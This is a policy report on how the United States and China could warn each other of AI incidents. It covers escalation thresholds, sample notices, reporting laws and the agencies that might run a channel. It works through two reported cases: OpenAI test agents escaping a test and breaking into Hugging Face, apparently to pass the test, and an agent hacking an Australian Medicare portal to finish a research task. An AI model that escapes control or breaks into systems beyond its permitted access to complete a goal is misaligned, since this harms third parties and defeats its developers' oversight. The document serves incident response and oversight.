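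In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado propose a short list of events that call for immediate escalation, regardless of how much harm has occurred so far. The list includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of the weights of a model that would greatly increase the risk of misuse, and a system that has evaded its developer's control. They explain that in such cases there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole path to harm.

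For other events, officials would first check that AI played a causal role and that the event was within scope, and look for a pattern of related incidents. They would then rate the harm on a five-level scale and consider whether it could spread across borders or become irreversible. A near miss could also justify a message. The result would be an escalation, a less urgent alert, or no action. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of the criteria because officials can rarely determine it at the start.

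The researchers tested the triggers on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. None of the ten was a theft of model weights or an escape from a known developer, so the most important triggers had little direct testing against real events, although the researchers also varied the details of each case.

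A rule with no fixed list of incidents would give the earliest warning. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that each developer write a "national security case", a structured argument that its system is safe to release, and report to its government any event that weakens a claim in that argument within 24 hours of discovering it. This is a sensible rule between a company and its own government because it catches near misses, but rival governments using it would send each other far too many reports and might reveal how developers protect their models.

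An AI agreement could combine the convention's concern with cross-border effects, the questionnaire from the health regulations, and the immediate triggers of Gomez and colleagues. One version might read:

> A government shall notify the other at once if an AI system may have escaped its developer's control and reached outside computers, or if someone may have stolen the weights of a model on an agreed list. It shall notify the other within 24 hours of any other AI incident that is potentially serious or still unexplained, if the incident could affect the other country or the other government could mistake it for an attack.

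The second paragraph of the draft always requires some connection with the other country, whereas under the health regulations any two positive answers are enough to require a notification. AI systems often do things that nobody can explain, so if "serious" and "unexplained" were enough, the United States would have to tell China about a self-driving bus that crashed in Ohio.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

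An incident in July 2026 is a real case for testing these thresholds. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring its models' ability to attack computers when agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack peaked from July 11 to 13, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Both companies are American, but a similar attack could have hit a company in Shenzhen.

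Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), the company had found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence at that point of access to customer data. It knew an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent used. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

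The company thought the model might be either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026) adds that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to analyze the attack. Because models like that are freely available, an American official could easily have suspected someone in China of the attack.

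OpenAI didn't know the answer either. On July 17 it asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the breach had affected its own data. On July 19 an internal alert led OpenAI to unexpected behavior in one of its tests, but its technical report states that nothing at the time connected this behavior with Hugging Face. The next day its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI announced its models' role on July 21, about ten days after the intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* also notes the delay.

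The table applies each threshold to what the companies knew on two dates, as if the United States and China had already had a warning channel. The results are judgments, because none of these rules covered AI between the two countries.

| Threshold | July 16: attacker unknown | July 20: traced to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident convention, adapted to AI | No clear duty, because nobody knows which country the system comes from | Notify if effects abroad are possible |
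| Health regulations, adapted to AI | Notify: the event is unusual and could spread | Notify |
| Numerical proposal | Unclear, because the cost is unknown | Still unclear, and the 48 hours have passed |
| Elmgren and Koh's definition | Probably no notice, because the event needs no urgent large-scale response | Probably no notice, unless the agents are still spreading |
| Gomez and colleagues | Probably an alert | Escalate at once, because the agents evaded their developer's control |
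| Ortega | No known developer to report it | Not covered as written, because the rule applies to publicly released systems |
| Combined draft above | Notify within 24 hours | Notify at once |

The criteria of Gomez and colleagues, written three months before the attack, would have called for a warning on July 20, even though the known damage was still modest. A rule that required deaths or large financial losses would have missed a striking example of loss of control. Their criteria would have been harder to apply on July 16, because the agent was still unidentified and might have been a criminal's tool working as its owner intended. The combined draft avoids this difficulty by including unexplained events, but it would produce more false alarms.

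A rule confined to released models would leave out some of the riskiest work. The models in the July incident were running in an internal test, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products. This gap in Ortega's proposal would be easy to close, since he mentions that developers could also write national security cases for systems they use only internally.

Possible effects abroad are the weakest part of the case for notifying China. On July 20, nobody had shown that the agents had entered a Chinese computer, but they had reached the open internet, and OpenAI was still finding out where they had been. According to VOA, Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, so effects abroad were a real possibility.

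### A draft notice

Elmgren and Koh suggest building a template from existing work, such as the OECD's reporting framework and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of past cases. The numerical proposal includes a description of the model, the type of failure, whether the operator has contained it, its impact, and follow-up measures. An urgent notice also needs to include what the recipient should do and when to expect more information.

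The next table contains three hypothetical messages from the United States to China. It assumes that OpenAI told the American government what it knew on each date.

| Field | First notice, July 20 | Update, July 29 | Final report, August 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of message | Report of an incident in the sender's country | Update and correction | Final report |
| When it happened | About July 11–13; start unknown | Start still under investigation | Main activity began July 8 and peaked July 11–13 |
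| When the developer traced it | July 20 | No change | No change |
| System involved | AI agents in an OpenAI test; exact models not confirmed | Includes a family of internal research models | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Number of agents | Unknown | Unknown | About 700 took part in the attack |
| Did a person order it? | No sign of this; not independently checked | OpenAI reports that it was unintended; outside review not complete | Outside review traces it to the agents' efforts to pass the test |
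| Known damage | Access to some internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face; full extent unknown | Use of an account at another service; full extent unknown | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories |
| Effects in your country | Unknown | Unknown; please report any you have found | None known to the sender, unless you have reported some |
| Is it still running? | Unknown; OpenAI is stopping the test | Most of the research models shut down by July 23; another version found and shut down today | The research models are shut down |
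| What we ask you to do | Check the attached network addresses and report any match | Check again, using the new list | Send questions for a joint review |
| Basis for this message | Company records; the US government has not verified them | Company records; verification under way | OpenAI's report and an outside review |
| Next message | July 21 at the same hour, even if nothing is new | August 5, or sooner if the facts change | None planned |

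The damage figures come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Forlini reports the number of agents, which the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research established in a review OpenAI requested. Until then, people had assumed that one or two agents carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). A sender that had guessed "one or two" on July 20 would have looked dishonest five weeks later.

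The most urgent field in a notice is whether the system is still running, and in this case it was also the easiest to get wrong. The attack on Hugging Face was over by July 20, but agents were still extending their access inside OpenAI's own systems on July 19. OpenAI reported that all work with the research models had been shut down by July 23, then found another version of them and shut it down on July 29. A notice that listed the incident as closed on July 23 would have needed a correction six days later.

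The notice leaves out how the agents got in, because a full technical account could help someone repeat the attack before other companies had fixed the same weakness. The recipient needs to know what to look for, and a list of network addresses would often be enough. The two governments could agree to send the technical details later, once a fix was available.

A form for asking another government about an incident would have been useful on July 16. If a Chinese company had suffered a similar intrusion that week, China could have asked whether the United States knew of an AI agent behind it. The US government might have asked OpenAI and truthfully replied that it knew of none. The form for replies should therefore offer "nothing known so far" instead of a plain "no", and require the replying government to write again if it learns more.

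### How fast to send it

A first notice could be automatic and approved in advance, like a launch notice. That would leave the sender less time to hesitate and the recipient less time to misread what it sees. But the rule has to specify the right facts to trigger a notice. An automatic notice on July 19 would have revealed only a security problem at a leading American AI company, without giving China anything to look for. By July 20, investigators had evidence that the agents had escaped and attacked someone else, which would have been a much better basis for a first notice.

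A fully verified report would have come five weeks later. A government can avoid choosing between speed and accuracy by sending several messages, as the European Union's cybersecurity rules already require of companies. Under those rules, as summarized by Gomez and colleagues, a company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Counting from July 20, the deadlines would have been July 21, July 23 and about August 20. OpenAI's public statements were close to this schedule. It issued "preliminary findings" on July 21 (Gokmen 2026, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack*) and its full report on August 26.

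Even an instant notice on July 20 would have come a week after the attack ended. Nearly all the delay came before OpenAI understood what its agents had done, so a faster line between governments would have saved a few hours at most. A faster line matters more when the developer notices an escape as it happens, or when the agents are still active abroad.

Early warnings will often be false alarms. Suppose companies in one country have two grave AI incidents a year and 500 minor ones. If the country sent a notice whenever it suspected a grave incident, it might report both grave ones and a tenth of the minor ones, or 52 a year. Only one notice in 26 would deserve a leader's attention. Watch officers could easily handle one a week, but ministers would soon stop reading them.

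Warnings would benefit from Gomez and colleagues' distinction between an alert, which would go only to the people who defend networks, and an escalation, which would also go to senior officials. The sender could upgrade or downgrade a warning as it learned more. It would also have to send a final message closing each warning, even a false alarm, so that the recipient's technicians knew when they could stop searching.

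A recipient's options depend on what it has already seen. If Chinese technicians had found nothing unusual by July 20, they could have searched their records for the listed addresses and warned companies that used Hugging Face. If they had been fighting an unexplained intrusion, they could have compared it with the American description and perhaps disconnected the affected machines. Their government would also have had a reason to delay any retaliation while it checked.

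When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared records on July 20, Hugging Face knew which credentials the attacker had taken, and OpenAI had found the same credentials in its agents' files. Neither company could have made the match alone. They could share this evidence within hours because they were both American companies with a business relationship and no reason to suspect each other of espionage. Chinese and American technicians would need an agreed way to compare a few such details without opening the rest of their records.

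## How a government would learn of an AI incident and judge it

The US Air Force knows about its own missile tests, but the US government usually learns that a company's AI system has misbehaved only if the company or the victim reports it.

The State Department already passes on information from private companies under the Chemical Weapons Convention. American firms send the industrial declarations the treaty requires to the Commerce Department, and the State Department forwards them to the treaty's organization in The Hague. Congress first had to pass a law requiring firms to report, and the United States submitted its first industrial declarations only in 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. An AI channel could divide the work the same way. But unlike chemical companies, which know months ahead what they have to count, AI companies may discover an incident long after it happened.

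### The breach of an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes figures about Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, the government agency that administers Medicare, runs the site. The agent's task, part of an internal OpenAI exercise, was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online, 2026) relays OpenAI's statement that the model was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. The agent found a way to run commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened anyone's medical records.

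On November 23 the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. The table follows the timeline that *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* drew from them in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. Details of the public announcement come from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). All times are Australian.

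| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---:|
| June 19, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal (June 18 in the United States) | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
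| September 15 | They confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency) and take the portal offline | 88 |
| September 17 | The agency briefs Gallagher's advisers | 90 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

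Most reports put the delay between the breach and the email at 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That figure runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email, so the true delay was closer to 83 days.

OpenAI didn't know about the breach for the first 54 days. It discovered the breach only because the intrusion into Hugging Face had led it to review earlier tests. The Australian government hadn't noticed either. At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A direct communication link between governments could not have shortened this part of the delay.

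The next 29 days are harder to excuse. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to learn more before it contacted anyone. Its staff also saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell, he said, as reported in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI now says it will notify affected parties even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. It told the state government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, which Kwon credited to new monitoring that raises an alarm during training. That is encouraging, but it is one case and came about a week after a public scandal.

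A meeting between senior figures didn't make up for the missing procedure. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It isn't publicly known whether Altman had heard about the breach by then.

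### Nine days inside the Australian government

The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office after the email arrived. OpenAI had sent the email to a mailbox that staff checked once a day, and had described the problem as a "security vulnerability". Gallagher said the mailbox also receives hoaxes. A staffed government link would have provided proof of who sent the message, and an officer would have read it that night.

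The staff who handled the email did roughly what a cyber security team should do. They checked that the weakness was real, looked for further damage and closed the site. The AI Safety Institute's specialists were best placed to explain an AI agent's behavior, but they were among the last to hear about the incident. The staff told the institute only after someone in the minister's office asked whether they had.

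The description of the breach also changed. OpenAI's email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister repeated this on September 18. Later that month, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The briefing also said there was no evidence of access to "data", although the email had said that the model read parts of internal files. Each office that summarizes a warning can make it sound a little more reassuring. A watch should forward the original text with any summary, and it needs a way to send corrections to everyone who received the first version.

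No American agency appears in Information Age's timeline between the breach and September 19. OpenAI wrote directly to Services Australia. The Signals Directorate then contacted OpenAI's Australian team and helped arrange a call with the company's security staff in San Francisco. The American government may have heard about the breach privately, since the two countries share intelligence closely, but nothing published suggests that it passed on the warning.

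In *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on September 25 that OpenAI's agents had also reached US government sites.

OpenAI's direct email to the victim was clumsy but acceptable between allied countries. If the agent had broken into a Chinese ministry, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to write to that ministry, and Chinese officials might well have doubted that the company was acting without the US government's knowledge. The US government would also have wanted to hear about the breach before Beijing asked. The company should tell the victim and its own government at the same time, so that neither has to wait.

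Most notices of AI incidents would not need to go through diplomats. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations around the world of incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. A channel between governments needs to carry only the few notices that meet their agreed threshold, but someone in the sending government has to see enough of the others to pick out those few.

### What companies must report by law

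Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each need a domestic system that makes major AI companies report serious incidents before the two could agree on when to notify each other. Several reporting laws already exist, though none was written with a diplomatic channel in mind.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
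| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Theft of or tampering with model weights, or loss of control, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable public authority |
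| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined largely as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice; duty in force since August 2025 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
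| China's measures on reporting cyber incidents, in force since November 2025 | Incidents above a set severity on an operator's own network | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | The sector's regulator and the police, or the provincial cyberspace office |

OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Medicare breach under the California law. Nobody died or was injured, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if the agent had also deceived the company in a dangerous way, and nothing published about the case suggests the agent did.

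If the law had applied and the clock had started on August 12, California's deadline would have been August 27 and New York's August 15, both well before the email to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to an emergency office in Sacramento or a financial regulator in New York. California's office may pass a report to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security, but it doesn't have to. Neither state operates a communication line to foreign governments, so a report could meet the legal requirements and still never reach the State Department.

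The federal government could close this gap without waiting for new state laws. It could ask both state offices to copy every urgent report to CAISI within the hour, although the offices could refuse an informal request. A federal reporting law would be more reliable. California's emergency office can recognize a federal rule as equivalent to the state's, and a company that follows the federal rule then meets its California duty too.

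The European rules come closer to what a warning channel needs. Companies can sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to outside computers. They have ten days to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm. Until an incident is resolved, they must provide an update at least every four weeks.

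However, the act covers models that a company has placed on the European market, and it is unclear how far it applies to an experimental model that never left the laboratory. European officials also have confidentiality duties, so the Commission will not share a report it receives unless it has a reason and a legal basis to do so. Elmgren and Koh describe domestic incident reporting in both the United States and China as underdeveloped, so an American developer may have a clearer duty to report an incident to the Commission than to its own federal government.

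China's cyber rules require much faster reporting, but they apply mainly to the victim. If a foreign AI agent disrupted a hospital in Chengdu badly enough, the hospital would have to report it within hours. If the incident was major, the provincial office would then have one hour to tell Beijing. The same rules wouldn't clearly require a Chinese company to tell anyone if its agent disrupted a hospital in Ohio. China's 2025 national emergency plan mentions AI security incidents, but it is a general framework for officials and doesn't specify what developers should report.

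Beijing is therefore likely to hear quickly about damage to Chinese networks and more slowly, if at all, about damage that Chinese companies cause abroad. The American state laws require the developer to report but allow more time. A channel needs reports from both the affected networks and the developers, since OpenAI and Hugging Face could identify the attacker only by comparing their records.

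Australia is now writing rules with its own case in mind. On November 10 Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to report immediately when their models "go rogue". But the recommendation itself only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Head Topics adds that it is still unclear how long companies will have to report, and that those that report in time can expect some protection from penalties.

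That protection could matter more than the exact deadline. A company's first notice may become evidence against it in court, so its lawyers have reason to ask for another week to investigate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would support mandatory reporting. Such support is easy to offer after an embarrassing breach, but Kwon also gave a practical reason for it. The company had been trying to invent a standard for its voluntary reports, and a legal standard would make clear what governments expect.

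A reporting law should set separate deadlines for telling the victim of an AI incident and for publishing a report of it. On September 16 OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing misbehavior by its models, with six reports that left out the Medicare breach. The framework puts cases involving a third party on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware. There are good reasons to delay publication while a victim repairs its systems, but they don't justify a delay in telling the victim.

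### Who would judge the report

The officers on watch can pass a report along, but someone else has to judge whether the event is serious, whether it is still happening and whether the company has described it correctly.

In the Medicare case, the agency's security staff rated the breach as low impact, but Albanese told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern". Both views made sense, because the agent took little of value from a minor website but had also worked around the restrictions on a government server to finish a research task. A cyber security team is used to measuring the damage, but an AI specialist would also ask what the same model could do on a more important server and how many copies of it were running with the same instructions.

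To judge whether an incident is over, a government would have to rely mostly on the developer's records. The victim's logs cover only its own machines, so they can't show where else an agent has been. OpenAI's search for past incidents covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses some 7,000 specialized processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, Information Age reports. No government office could repeat that search overnight. A government specialist could still test particular claims, for example by comparing the victim's log for one hour with the developer's record of the agent's actions in that hour. The specialist could also ask who had confirmed that the model was switched off, and how.

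CAISI is the obvious American body for this work. It is part of the Commerce Department, as is the office that collects chemical declarations. Elmgren and Koh note that CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from the major American developers before release, and that the government's AI Action Plan directs it to set standards for responding to AI incidents. Because of those agreements, its staff may already know what a model can do and whom to call at the company.

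But CAISI tests models that companies plan to release, and the model that entered the Medicare portal was never meant for the public. CAISI also works with developers largely through voluntary agreements, so a company may be able to say nothing about an incident. It is a testing and standards body, not an emergency service, and would need someone to answer calls overnight. An on-call rota would cost less than putting a specialist on every shift, and eight specialists could each take one week in eight alongside their ordinary jobs.

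Elmgren and Koh suggest that the office have a State Department director and a CAISI deputy, which would bring diplomatic and technical judgment together. They don't say how the two would divide the work. The deputy could rate the event and approve the technical wording, while the director could decide whether to send the warning and deal with the diplomatic consequences.

CAISI and the State Department might disagree about whether to send an alert. CAISI depends on companies to let it test their models, and its parent department promotes American industry, so it may hesitate to embarrass a developer. The State Department may hesitate for diplomatic reasons, such as a summit the following week. The government could limit the delay by letting either official send a basic alert alone if the other has not replied within an hour. The alert would give only the time, the networks at risk and a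 contact, and the two officials could discuss the rest afterward.

The State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, which leads the department's work on AI-related threats, would be well placed to handle the policy side of a channel. Its diplomats could negotiate the message format, run the regular meetings with the other country and take the watch officer's first call when a warning came in. The bureau would not need its own watch because the center already keeps one nearby.

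### Other hosts in Washington

The Treasury would be a poor place for the watch, since a tariff dispute could then interfere with a warning about a runaway agent. Its role in talks with Beijing would still help in getting an agreement signed, because it can reach senior Chinese officials through economic negotiations. After President Trump's visit there, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would begin discussing a "protocol" to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, probably within four to eight weeks.

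The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian government networks and helps companies protect the power grid, hospitals and other essential services. It took over the work of US-CERT, which handled technical exchanges with Russia under the 2013 cyber arrangement. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, once the law's rules take effect. CISA is therefore more likely to hear from an American victim than from the developer whose agent caused the damage. Its best role may be to pass foreign warnings from the center to the operators who need them.

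The military has many staff on duty at night, and only it would know immediately that one of its autonomous weapons had malfunctioned. Elmgren and Koh still prefer civilian hosts because they think military contacts suffer most when relations worsen. China canceled several military dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. But they also report that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after crises in 1999 and 2001, so a line outside the military does not guarantee an answer. Russia's Defense Ministry, by contrast, has kept its end of the nuclear link working throughout the war in Ukraine.

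The argument for civilian hosts therefore mainly concerns China, and it is fairly modest. A civilian host would also need some way to get reports about the Pentagon's own AI systems. The center's deputy director, who is already a military officer, could be responsible for bringing reports about AI weapons to the watch. The Pentagon would need a standing order to send them, because a commander dealing with a stray drone may not think to report it.

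### From the company to a foreign government

The next table gives estimates of how long a warning would take if an American company's AI agent had entered computers abroad. Times are counted from when the developer first sees evidence of the intrusion. The figures for a prepared system are assumptions. In the slow column, the figures for the first and last steps come from the Medicare case, and the rest are assumptions.

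| Step | Prepared system | Slow system |
|---|---:|---:|
| The developer establishes that its agent reached outside computers and calls CAISI | 24 hours | 29 days |
| CAISI questions the developer and rates the event | 4 hours | 2 days |
| The State Department approves a warning | 2 hours | 3 days |
| A watch officer checks and sends it | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| The counterpart center translates it and reaches the people who defend the networks | 5 hours | 5 days |
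| Total | 36 hours | About 39 days |

The watch officer's step is short in either case. The developer accounts for two-thirds of the total time in the prepared case, which suggests that requiring companies to report would save far more time than better equipment at the center. Twenty-four hours is also ambitious, since OpenAI's fastest reported notice to an Australian government took up to 48 hours, even without an American agency in between.

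A government could act faster when an agent was still active. The developer would call CAISI as soon as it suspected an escape, the State Department's duty official would join the call, and the watch officer would send a short alert that the two governments had agreed on in advance. This process might take three or four hours, but it would also produce more false alarms, so governments should use it only for systems that nobody can confirm are switched off.

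In the Medicare case, such a system would have helped most between August 12 and September 10. If OpenAI had called CAISI on August 12, the Australian government could have been warned by about August 14, four weeks earlier than it was. If OpenAI had still waited until September 10 to tell anyone, the American steps would have added perhaps seven hours, and a staffed Australian desk would have eliminated most of the five days that passed before the Signals Directorate heard.

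Questions from abroad would follow the same route in reverse. If China asked whether an agent in one of its hospitals came from an American company, the watch officer would pass the question to CAISI, which would have to ask every major developer at once. Each company would need someone on duty at night with permission to search its records. The search might find nothing even if the agent was American, because a customer could be running a freely available model on its own machines. If a developer found a match, CAISI would need the company's consent, or a legal power it may not have, before the center could tell Beijing.

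## The AI incident channel agreed by the United States and China in 2026

If CAISI did trace the agent in a Chinese hospital to an American company, the center would have no counterpart in Beijing to tell. The center's main partner is Russia. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but two months later they had published almost nothing about how it would work.

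### The agreement of September 2026

Officials from the two countries last discussed AI formally in May 2024. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds it remarkable that more than two years passed without another official dialogue (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) lists AI risks among the matters the two presidents reviewed in November 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks between their governments when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

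Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel on September 20, when he and US trade representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent wanted the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a means of communication, not a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips, an issue Beijing has long wanted to reopen.

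China did not immediately accept the American proposal. The official Chinese account, published in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the exchanges as candid and constructive, but Stanciuc notes that it did not address the proposal.

The United States and China agreed to the channel at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, which lasted from September 23 to 25, 2026. Each government published its own account, and no joint text appears to be public. The American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its sentences on AI. The Chinese account is in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), and Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) describes the AI agreement as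 part of an eight-point consensus.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | Artificial intelligence |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Already established | Agreed to establish |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed to establish | Agreed to establish |

The two accounts agree on the channel, and their agreement has some value because governments often describe the same summit quite differently. Both also refer to the channel as something still to be set up, so it did not yet exist when the summit ended.

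The names differ because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept using its own. Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, so a government that preferred to stay silent could later claim that the channel didn't cover an ordinary agent in a hospital database. A single definition in both languages would rule out that claim.

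These announcements are a weaker commitment than even a signed memorandum. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Either government could let the channel lapse, and the only published promise to the other it would break is the few sentences in these announcements.

Beijing also avoided saying that it had adopted an American idea. On September 28 a foreign reporter suggested to the Chinese foreign ministry that the arrangement's narrow focus on safety and warnings reflected Washington's approach more than China's. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking with the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

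### The meetings in November

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the wider dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release.

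According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent said either side should be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models. If that short paraphrase is accurate, it is good news, because the channel would carry governments' reports about systems from their own countries. The cyber link with Russia apparently never carried such reports.

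Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. Its account does not mention the incident channel.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is broader than the 2024 affirmation by Biden and Xi that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but less firmly recorded.

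It could still help with warnings. If both governments say that machines must not start major operations, an autonomous weapon that attacks on its own has malfunctioned by their shared standard. The government that owns it can report the malfunction without defending the attack.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due the following week. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both sides had confirmed November 27, and this appears to be the only published report to give a date. On November 24, Abiri (2026) still described the dialogue as upcoming in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, and suggested that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. No account of a meeting on November 27 appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the two sides met or settled anything.

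American specialists had not expected much. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thought the modest results in September might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. The leaders could discuss the subject again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

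### What the two governments have left open

The next table compares what is publicly known about the 2026 channel with the rules for missile launch notices between the United States and Russia.

| Question | 2026 channel | Launch notices |
|---|---|---|
| Which events call for a message? | Serious incidents, with no published test of seriousness | Every launch of two types of missile |
| Which office sends and receives it? | Unknown | A center in each capital |
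| Who is on duty? | Unknown | Staff chosen by each government |
| What must the message contain? | Unknown | Date, launch area and impact area |
| When must it arrive? | No published deadline | At least 24 hours before the launch |
| Must the recipient reply? | Unknown | No |
| How can a government leave? | No binding commitment is public | With 12 months' notice |

The two governments may have settled some of this in private, but a Chinese commentary suggests they had not done so in September. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that a person involved in the negotiations for China blamed a lack of time and said the two countries would take up specific issues in November.

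Yuyuan Tantian wanted the two governments to agree first on what counts as a major risk and which behavior amounts to a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information to share. It also wanted consequences for a government that fails to report, which goes well beyond the voluntary warnings Bessent seems to have in mind. The commentary isn't official policy, and Beijing usually prefers looser arrangements with Washington, but it suggests that some people close to the Chinese side want binding rules.

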